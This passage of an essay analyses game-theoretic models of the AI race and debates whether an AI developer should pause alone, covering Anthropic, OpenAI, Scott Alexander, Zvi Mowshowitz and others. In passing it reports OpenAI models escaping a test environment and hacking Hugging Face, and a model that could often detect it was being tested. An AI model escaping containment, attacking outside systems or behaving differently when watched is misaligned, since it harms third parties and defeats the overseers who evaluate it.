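A player faces the same expected damage from the catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, whether it leads or follows, so the damage doesn't affect which option is better. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, however large *D* is. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*, because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose.

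Suppose that *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The players race once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only above 262.5. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to 512.5 and leaves the first unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region between them.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, but in Tan's race waiting gives no protection, because the rival will deploy an equally risky system anyway. The result depends on this assumption, since the model compares deploying only with letting the rival deploy and leaves out the possibility that neither will. Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that the race is already under way, which makes the opponent's acceleration "the default". That may be realistic, but a model that assumes the rival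 will persist can't be evidence that restraint would fail to change the rival's course.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

The harm from the catastrophe no longer cancels out if one player is more careful than the other. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Leading then has an extra benefit of 0.1 × 1,000, or 100, which Tan calls the *saviour premium*, and the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless. With the two percentages swapped, it would deploy only if the prize were worth at least about 157. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic,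 OpenAI and xAI have all justified their part in the race by claiming a superior approach to safety, but at most one of the companies can be the safest.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the loser were sure of half the prize, neither player would have a reason to hurry. A large enough penalty for deploying an unsafe system would also work, but Tan concedes that nobody could pay the ideal penalty, which is twice the cost of the catastrophe. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the race's surplus to speed up safety research. One developer acting alone could promise to share its winnings, which would give its rival less reason to hurry if the rival believed the promise.

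### Is racing better whatever the others do?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

1. There are several independent actors.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do, a property called *dominance*.
4. Everyone would be better off if all of them showed restraint.
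5. Structural barriers prevent anyone from enforcing an agreement.

According to Dasdan's theorem, if all five conditions hold, universal racing is the only equilibrium and will persist without radical change. This result depends mostly on dominance, which means that racing is each actor's best choice whatever the others do. If so, everyone will race, so the important question is whether AI development has this property.

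Dasdan argues that accelerating is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a developer's best choice whatever its rivals do. A developer that accelerates while its rivals hold back gains a decisive lead, and one that holds back while they accelerate becomes obsolete. But he also argues that a race is so likely to produce an unsafe system that even the winner's expected value is negative. If that were also true of a developer accelerating alone, it would do better to hold back when its rivals did, and accelerating would not be dominant. Dasdan could reply that a developer without competitors would have time to be careful. Whether accelerating is dominant then depends on how much safer that developer's system would be, which we can't determine from the theorem.

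One of Dasdan's examples also seems to lack dominance. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they fear that others will, but nobody has a reason to withdraw if everyone else leaves their money in. He accepts that without dominance the tragedy is "no longer structurally inevitable".

The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI development may resemble this kind of case. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. In a *stag hunt*, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In the post's example, two sides are equally likely to win, the benefit of winning is as large as the harm of losing, and the winner's system might cause a catastrophe that ruins both.

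If the rival builds, building is the better choice because the chance of catastrophe is the same either way, as in Tan's cancellation. If the rival pauses, a side that builds creates a risk that would not otherwise exist. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than pausing when the chance of catastrophe is above 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, a 0.9 chance of gaining 1 balances a 0.1 chance of losing 9. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

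Tan and the post therefore agree about what a developer should do if its rival is going to build, but they differ on whether the rival might hold off. Racing together is still an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so the post shows only that a stable pause is possible, and a developer would still need a reason to expect one.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with a prisoner's dilemma and revises its payoffs in two steps. The numbers only rank the outcomes for one actor.

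| Payoffs | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see them | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers of an AI race include losing control of AI, its misuse by the winner, and a war to stop a rival from winning. The leader may not achieve domination, because a rival could steal its model or sabotage its data centres before the lead became decisive.

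Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the last row that racing is no longer dominant. Strictly speaking this is right, but in that row racing is still better than holding back if the rival races, and equally good if the rival holds back. On these numbers, an actor with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Their case is stronger when they add that cooperation has further benefits, which would break the tie, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. A country that races may convince others that they must do the same, or that mutual restraint is hopeless.

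They take no position on what an actor should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. In July 2025 they thought a real race had not begun, citing low government investment and the movement of staff between laboratories and countries. Their argument is weaker once a race is under way, because rivals then need no convincing to race.

### Four outcomes for two states

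Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would pause out of self-interest. Two states are trying to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Each decides once whether to race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause and make its system as safe as possible, which carries none. The benefit of a safe win is 1, and *C* is the cost of a catastrophe on the same scale. The model has four possible results, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

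- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** racing together and pausing together are both equilibria, so the result depends on what each expects of the other.
- **Subversion:** the state in front pauses and the one behind races.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.

Each state has two thresholds for *C*, one for pausing if its rival pauses and another for pausing even if its rival races. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, they are

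(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/0.3 − 1 and 0.85(eᴮ − 1)/0.3 − 1,

where *B* is the advantage in speed that a state gets by racing. *B* equals 0.15/σ, and σ stands for uncertainty about the technology. If σ is 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. A state would thus join a pause if it thought a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but would pause alone only if it thought it almost nine times as bad.

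The same formulas apply to a state with a moderate lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, which has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Lead | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *C* below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | – | Above 3.6 |

With this lead, one state's restraint can bring about the other's. If *C* is 5, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The rival would race if the leader did, because a catastrophe might then happen anyway, but it prefers to pause once the leader has paused. If *C* is 2, the leader still pauses, but the rival races to overtake it.

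Pausing alone can be rational in this model, though it never is in Tan's race, mainly because a state that "pauses" here can still win, and its system is then safe. It has about an 18 per cent chance of beating an equal rival that races, so pausing alone reduces the total risk from 15 to about 12 per cent. A laboratory that closed down would have no chance of winning, so the model supports going slowly and carefully more than it supports giving up.

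Greater uncertainty also makes pausing more attractive. If σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to about 2.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that more players would probably make pausing less attractive. They also cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. This evidence does point to growing concern, but it doesn't show whether any government puts *C* above 1.6, let alone 8.9.

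### How people react to a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested reactions directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more at once. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

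A winner who had always played unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in each of the other groups. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but the players were not. A separate test of players' appetite for gambling also did not predict how they played.

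The rival's last move mattered more. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played unsafe as after it played safe. In another, which allowed for differences between pairs, the link was weaker and just short of statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice rose by about a third for each step a player was behind. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reversed slightly. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against reading them as proof that one move caused the next.

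They also calculated which strategies would be equilibria. Two players who always play safe can expect 59 units each. If one switches to always playing unsafe, that player can expect 121.6 units multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Playing safe is therefore the better reply to a safe rival only if the maximum risk is above 1 − 59/121.6, or about 51.5 per cent. By a similar calculation, playing unsafe is the better reply to an unsafe rival as long as the maximum risk is below about 92.1 per cent.

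| Maximum risk | Equilibria if players must always play safe or always play unsafe |
|---|---|
| Below 51.5% | Both unsafe |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| Above 92.1% | Both safe |

The results change when players can copy each other. Always playing safe is not an equilibrium at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, because a rival can play unsafe once, copy the safe player from then on, and win by half a step with hardly any risk. At 10 and 60 per cent, both players play unsafe throughout in every equilibrium. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and then copy each other, so restraint can last in this game, but only if it depends on the rival's restraint.

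The percentages don't carry over to AI, because only a winner could suffer a setback in this game, whereas a catastrophe of the kind Tan describes would also hit a developer that held back. The players were also members of the public competing for a few pounds. Still, a developer that treats its rivals' conduct as fixed assumes they will ignore its restraint, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

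### How likely must it be that the others follow?

A simple calculation shows how much these reactions matter. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if all the developers continue, *q* the risk if A stops and the others don't, and *s* the risk if they all stop. Let *r* be the chance that A's stopping leads the others to stop. The risk if A stops is then *rs* + (1 − *r*)*q*, which is lower than *p* when

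*r*(*p* − *s*) > (1 − *r*)(*q* − *p*).

The left side is the expected benefit of being followed, and the right side is the expected harm of stopping alone. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 25 per cent, *q* is 28 per cent and *s* is 5 per cent. Stopping alone slightly raises the risk here, perhaps because A was the most careful developer. The condition becomes 20*r* > 3(1 − *r*), so stopping reduces the risk if *r* is above 3/23, or about 13 per cent.

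| Chance that the others follow | Risk if A stops, with *q* = 28% | Risk if A stops, with *q* = 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |
| 5% | 26.9% | 21.2% |
| 13% | 25.0% | 19.8% |
| 30% | 21.1% | 16.9% |
| 50% | 16.5% | 13.5% |

In the last column, *q* is below *p*, so the answer is reversed. Stopping reduces the risk to below 25 per cent even if nobody follows, so A doesn't need to predict its rivals' response.

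If three rivals each had an independent 50 per cent chance of following A, all three would follow 12.5 per cent of the time, just short of what A needs in the first case. But their decisions are unlikely to be independent, and the risk may also fall if only one or two stop. On the other hand, *r* should not include rivals who would have stopped anyway.

A *conditional pause*, a halt that depends on rivals halting too or that ends if they don't follow, can be worth trying even if rivals are unlikely to follow. Suppose A stops for three months and resumes if nobody joins it, and that this failed attempt raises the risk only from 25 to 25.5 per cent. A then needs just a 2.4 per cent chance of being followed to justify the pause. But a short pause may also persuade fewer rivals, which would offset some of this advantage.

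The public dispute over whether a laboratory should stop alone is partly about *q* and *r*. A company that wants to continue has an interest in a high estimate of *q*.

### When a leader stops, its followers slow down

There is reason to expect *q* to be lower than *p*, at least when it is the leader that stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader that gets about 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader's advances. If the leader halts, the follower gradually runs out of advances to pick up and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Safety research can continue in the meantime.

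In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds, so the leader can use the extra time to make its later systems safer. That time is limited, though, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months. Gan stresses that both countries gain if they pause together. The numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, and the catch-up time depends heavily on how much the follower copies.

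Slowing down can also backfire in this model. Two of the domestic rules that Gan examines lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's: a monthly ceiling on risk, and a delay before a company may use its newest models for research. They hold the leader back late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. A single *q* for "restraint" is therefore too crude, because whether restraint helps can depend on its timing and form.

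Market structure could also lower *q*. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. If a firm left and the remaining firms absorbed its staff and computers, the industry might become somewhat safer, though it might not if investors sent new money to the firm's most reckless rival.

Even when the rival also pauses, the benefit may not last. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In the main example, the time the trailing country needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years, and an agreement stops being in both countries' interest after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. A leader deciding whether to pause should therefore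 ask how long its rivals would also pause, and what it could do with the time.

### What "not pivotal" can mean

A developer may be right that its choice alone would not decide the outcome. But to show that stopping would be futile, it would also have to show that its rivals would not follow, and that stopping alone would neither reduce the risk nor gain useful time.

The difference between these claims is clearest when rivals would copy a developer's restraint. That developer is still not pivotal, but like bystander 3 in Baier and colleagues' car accident scenario, it can't say that the outcome was beyond its control.

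A halt can also work as a signal, but its effect depends on the rivals' incentives. In the Trust world of Roussel and colleagues, both states already want to pause together, so a costly and visible halt may give the other side the assurance it lacks. In the Preemption world, a halt would not persuade the rival to pause, because the rival would race even if it were certain that the first state had stopped. A developer that thinks it is in the Preemption world could try to change the payoffs, by sharing the prize or supporting inspections, before concluding that it has no influence.

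Delay matters even if no rival changes its mind. If another year of safety research would make a catastrophe avoidable, a leader that slows its followers by a year may be pivotal to whether the catastrophe happens, not only when. The strict definition already allows for this, provided that "keeping to the same conduct" means that the followers continue their projects, including copying the leader, rather than make the same progress.

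The developer closest to being powerless in all these ways is a small one, well behind the leaders. Nobody copies its methods, and nobody would notice if it left the race. A leading laboratory does not fit this description well, because its rivals learn from its work and watch what it does.

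## Must an AI developer stop if its rivals would continue?

Anthropic, one of the two leading AI companies, argued in June 2026 that stopping alone would achieve little. It said that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a joint one but would mostly give the lead to companies that continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A worthwhile pause would need several well-resourced laboratories to agree on what would start and end it and who would oversee it. The same week, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, said that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI wanted democratic governments to set the rules.

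### A resignation and two essays

The pressure to slow down grew in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A week later more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask any company to slow down first.

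On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a thread quoted by Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its safety work was sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks without government action or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), replied that Coxon was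 correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Later that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators whatever its rivals did, but the limits on pace would require the rest of the industry to take part and, for some kinds of coordination, governments to help overcome legal obstacles.

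Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed pacing, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

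The two leading companies agreed to admit inspectors independently, but to slow the industry only if they acted together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and said that Anthropic had taken some first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop AI first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

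The remark in brackets has no condition about rivals. If Amodei means it, Anthropic would stop once it lost confidence that it could build AI safely, even if OpenAI kept racing, so the futility of stopping alone is not what ultimately justifies Anthropic in carrying on. The promise is weaker because Anthropic, which has the most to lose from stopping, would also judge whether it had to.

A short halt by one company is possible. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez describes how OpenAI suspended its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more tests. But about half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and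 OpenAI released it anyway.

### Scott Alexander's case against stopping alone

Some critics wanted companies to stop altogether, even if their rivals continued. The blogger Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and argued against it in *Against SURA* in the autumn of 2026. Under his definition, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his reply, supporters of SURA believe that companies that take the danger of AI seriously have a moral duty to stop, even if they think the race will go on without them. Supporters also believe that these companies' employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. They think countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries race on. The definition adds that supporters have no plan for what happens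 if the race continues anyway.

Alexander is in favour of a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. In March 2026 he published a satirical dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which one speaker keeps proposing a treaty with China and the other keeps replying that America can't pause alone. But he thinks Plan A will probably fail, and he wants to keep a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) roughly like this:

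1. Safety-minded companies race ahead and widen their lead over the rest.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one system safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up.

Alexander's main complaint about SURA is that a company that stops today will have no lead to use at step 3. SURA might make Plan A slightly more likely, but it would do so by damaging the plan he expects people to need.

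How good this argument is depends largely on how well Plan C would work. Suppose, for illustration, that a worldwide pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would end well 95 per cent of the time. A campaign for unilateral stops raises the 10 per cent to 15, but lowers Plan C's chance of success, *c*. The campaign gains 0.05 × (0.95 − *c*) and loses 0.85 times the drop in *c*, which gives these break-even points:

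| Plan C's chance of success without the campaign | Largest drop in that chance the campaign could justify |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.6 percentage points |
| 10% | 5 percentage points |

Alexander gives a really good version of Plan C a 90 per cent chance of success or better. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, he explained that he puts the overall risk of doom at 25 per cent and assumes that such a plan would cut it to a little less than half that. On his numbers, almost any damage to Plan C would outweigh the campaign's benefits. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz finds it easy to see how the chance of disaster could be 90 per cent or more, because laboratories might carry out a workable plan badly, or align their systems and then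 do something ruinous with them. If so, the campaign could halve Plan C's chance of success and still do as much good as harm.

People who share Alexander's aims can therefore reject his conclusion just because they are more pessimistic about alignment. They disagree with him about strategy, and a principle about responsibility will not settle that disagreement.

### Zvi Mowshowitz on doing the thing at all

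Mowshowitz begins with a duty: "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He rejects outright the argument that doing something evil is fine because someone else will. Here he and Alexander disagree about what a company may do regardless of its effect on the AI race. Their disagreement resembles Glover's difficulty with the scientist who takes the weapons job.

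He doesn't treat the duty as absolute, though. He says he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), and he allows that the costs and benefits could sometimes justify building the dangerous thing, as long as nobody pretends that this makes it innocent. A company therefore needs a very good reason to continue, and "our rivals would continue" is not enough by itself.

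Most of Mowshowitz's reply concerns strategy. He agrees that Plan A may well fail and that much of the remaining hope lies in Plan C, but he argues that what each person or group should do can differ from what the whole world should do. If almost everybody is already working on the fallback, another person calling for a halt may do more good than another person working in a laboratory. Alexander judges SURA by what would happen if everyone who listened adopted it, whereas Mowshowitz considers the effect of adopting it a little more widely and expects reasonable versions to help even Plan C.

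Mowshowitz defends campaigning by its marginal effects while rejecting that defense when a laboratory uses it to justify building. These positions are in some tension, but the difference is defensible, because only the laboratory is asking to be excused for endangering other people.

### Geoffrey Irving on a pause that can end

Alexander's definition covers only companies that stop with no plan for what comes next. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objects that this is the weakest version of the idea. He proposes instead that a leading laboratory announce a halt to its research on making models more capable, or at least to its largest training runs, and start training again if others don't follow. During the halt, it would move its staff to alignment and products rather than dismissing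 them.

This is a conditional pause, and it answers much of Alexander's worry about the fallback. The company loses part of its lead, but it keeps its researchers and income and can return to the race.

Irving also disputes the assumption that a company would find it easier to promise a conditional pause than simply to pause. A company that simply pauses can define the halt to suit its own teams and projects, and work out later how to fit it to what others do. But to keep a promise to pause if others do, it has to decide whether they really have. The evidence is ambiguous and the rivals have reasons to mislead it, and companies don't usually act on evidence of that sort.

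Irving's disagreement with Alexander is partly about strategy and partly about pivotality in the wider sense, which includes how rivals might respond. Neither thinks a laboratory could end the race by stopping if everyone else continued. Irving thinks the laboratory should find out whether they would continue.

A rival that knows the pause will end if nobody joins can simply wait for it to end, and the company running the trial has a commercial interest in declaring it a failure. The company could reduce the second problem by announcing beforehand what would count as following and letting outside evaluators judge whether rivals had done so. Whether a rival would wait depends on whether it would prefer a joint pause, as the models of AI races showed.

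### Vitalik Buterin on racing with good intentions

Buterin objects that Plan C is a bad rule for everyone to follow. He takes this standard from Alexander, who in his own essays of the 2010s urged people to behave in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In those essays Alexander praised "asymmetric weapons", such as honest argument, which work better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin puts Plan C in the same class as violence because any group that thinks it is the good side can use the plan's reasoning to justify racing. He finds that the plan differs in tone from the openly nationalistic case for American dominance in AI but recommends basically the same thing.

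Alexander could reply, as David Lyons did about such tests, that a fair description of the act has to include what others will do. The rule is then "race only if the others would race anyway". Each developer sees the others racing and concludes that the condition holds, so everyone races. The results are much better if everyone instead adopts a rule of stopping whenever enough others are willing to stop.

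Alexander says he accepts that better rule. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his reply to Buterin, in which he repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He also acknowledges that those companies might fail to agree on one.

The dispute is therefore narrower than the posts' titles suggest. Buterin's argument rests on a duty to act on principles that others could share. It is strongest against the first step of Plan C, in which companies widen their lead before they bargain, because each month of acceleration gives their rivals another reason to distrust them. It is weaker against a company that has made a serious offer, received no answer and then continued with care.

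### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading companies had written their rivals' conduct into their safety policies well before this dispute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous abilities. A revision in April 2025 allows OpenAI to relax these requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Rodriguez points out. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the competitor has released such a system, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

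In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some measures to the whole industry, arguing that they do little good unless everyone adopts them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to hold back models that it lacked adequate safeguards for. The February 2026 revision loosened this commitment. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the industry, and it promised a delay if the company's leaders judged both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A condition about leading makes some sense, because a leader has time to spare and its followers copy it, but when two companies are almost level, each can deny that it is ahead.

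A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards when rivals are reckless is much easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. If a competitor already sells a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, refusing the same customer protects people much less than it otherwise would. But a rival's uncontrollable system does not make the developer's own any safer. Unless disaster is already certain, removing one dangerous system still lowers the total risk, however careless the other developers are.

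These clauses also count against the claim that nobody would follow a company that held back, because they are written evidence that developers adjust to one another. Under OpenAI's clause, one reckless competitor can give a more careful company grounds to weaken its safeguards, and can remove those grounds by improving its own. A company prepared to weaken its safeguards in response to rivals has no obvious reason to rule out strengthening them when rivals do.

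### Promising to stop together

In March 2026 the group StopTheRace.ai organised a protest at the offices of AI companies to demand that each commit to stopping its AI research if every other major company agreed to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* called this a reasonable request that was very unlikely to succeed. Hassabis had informally agreed to something similar, and Anthropic had expressed interest, but its revised policy did not include an explicit commitment.

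In an interview in January, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. He answered "I think so" and added that the coordination would be hard, as Shapira recounts in *Special Report*.

Pledges to stop if everyone else does matter because they bring the remaining companies closer to being pivotal. Suppose that any one of the four developers' systems is enough for disaster, and that a pledge is binding. With no pledges, developer A can prevent the disaster only if the other three also change course, so its degree of responsibility is 1/4. If B pledges, A needs only C and D to change course, and its degree rises to 1/3. It rises to 1/2 once C has also pledged, and to 1 once D has, because A can then prevent the disaster by pledging too.

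A developer that pledges to stop if its rivals do gives up little by signing, because it can continue if they refuse. A developer that says it would stop if the others did, but won't sign, undermines its own excuse for continuing. It may have a fair objection to the wording, because nobody has settled how to verify a pause or what exactly would have to stop. In that case, it should say what wording it would accept.

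A conditional pledge can also be so demanding that it commits a developer to nothing. If it requires every company in every country to take part, one government or one small laboratory far behind the leaders can block it. In June, Anthropic spoke of agreement among several well-resourced laboratories, which suggests a more practical condition. Informal remarks are not binding, however. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the employees' letter, urged laboratories to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily before the US government got involved.

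Anthropic committed on its own to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI soon said it would do the same. This precedent is encouraging, but admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than halting research. Anthropic's example also may not have been decisive, since Altman said that pacing had already been a major topic at OpenAI for weeks.

### Who made the race hard to stop?

A developer that says it can't stop the race may have helped to start it. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitive pressure leads others to copy them. Amodei acknowledges that this works best for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws the natural conclusion that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence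 as well as towards better practices.

In September, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, published a piece called "You can't do safety from second place", which Shapira lists in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*. Two months later, Amodei wrote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If he is right, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep some of its influence.

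As an example of that influence, he says that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is hard to reconcile with the view that rivals would see a pause only as a chance to overtake. Copying a practice that helps with hiring is easier than copying one that costs billions, but a company that claims to raise standards across its industry needs more evidence before it can also claim that its restraint would influence no one.

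Anthropic's use of its own models adds to its influence on the pace of AI development. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. The developer with the top model has choices between full speed and a complete halt. For example, the programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), proposed that this developer agree not to use the model for frontier AI research while everyone else could. The frontier could still advance, because somebody else could use the model to build a better one, although Howard said it would stand still by definition. Howard himself doesn't want a slowdown.

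Opposing common rules would be more serious than racing, since both companies recommend those rules as the remedy. Mikhail Samin, an opponent of Anthropic, alleges that the company lobbied against regulation, including a requirement that companies have policies like its own, and mostly didn't support SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill. He also claims that its lobbyists tell governments much less about the danger than the company tells the public. But Amodei publicly fought a 2025 proposal to stop American states from regulating AI, and he now wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules. What companies have told legislators in private would be better evidence than Samin's allegations or Amodei's public positions.

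A company that helped speed up a race may be unable to end it by stopping now, but it has a weaker claim to be excused. If a developer could foresee that its products would make rivals more determined, it is responsible for choosing to release them, and it has a stronger duty than a latecomer to help repair the damage. Governments share the blame for the lack of common rules, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have made Trump or China agree to slow down.

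Amodei thinks that pausing made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He may be right, but AI companies spent the next three years building the competition that now makes a pause so hard, and they could have spent some of that time preparing for one.

### Employees who stay and employees who leave

An employee has even less control over the race than the company does. Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not slow it by itself, and Anthropic can hire another pretraining researcher. He left anyway, for reasons closer to those of Williams's George than to a forecast of what leaving would achieve. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates at length, he described colleagues at Anthropic who understood the risks well but felt obliged to build the technology because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.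 He thought it arrogant for a private company to stake so much on the belief that there was no better path. He asked other researchers whether they would keep their heads down and tell themselves that it was happening anyway.

A resignation can have effects beyond the loss of one worker. Mowshowitz considers it obvious that people who quit major laboratories while sounding the alarm raise awareness, and Alberto writes that concern about safety became mainstream after Coxon's resignation. Amodei's first essay followed in the same month, but he attributes his change of mind to the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face, so the timing is weak evidence that the resignation influenced the company.

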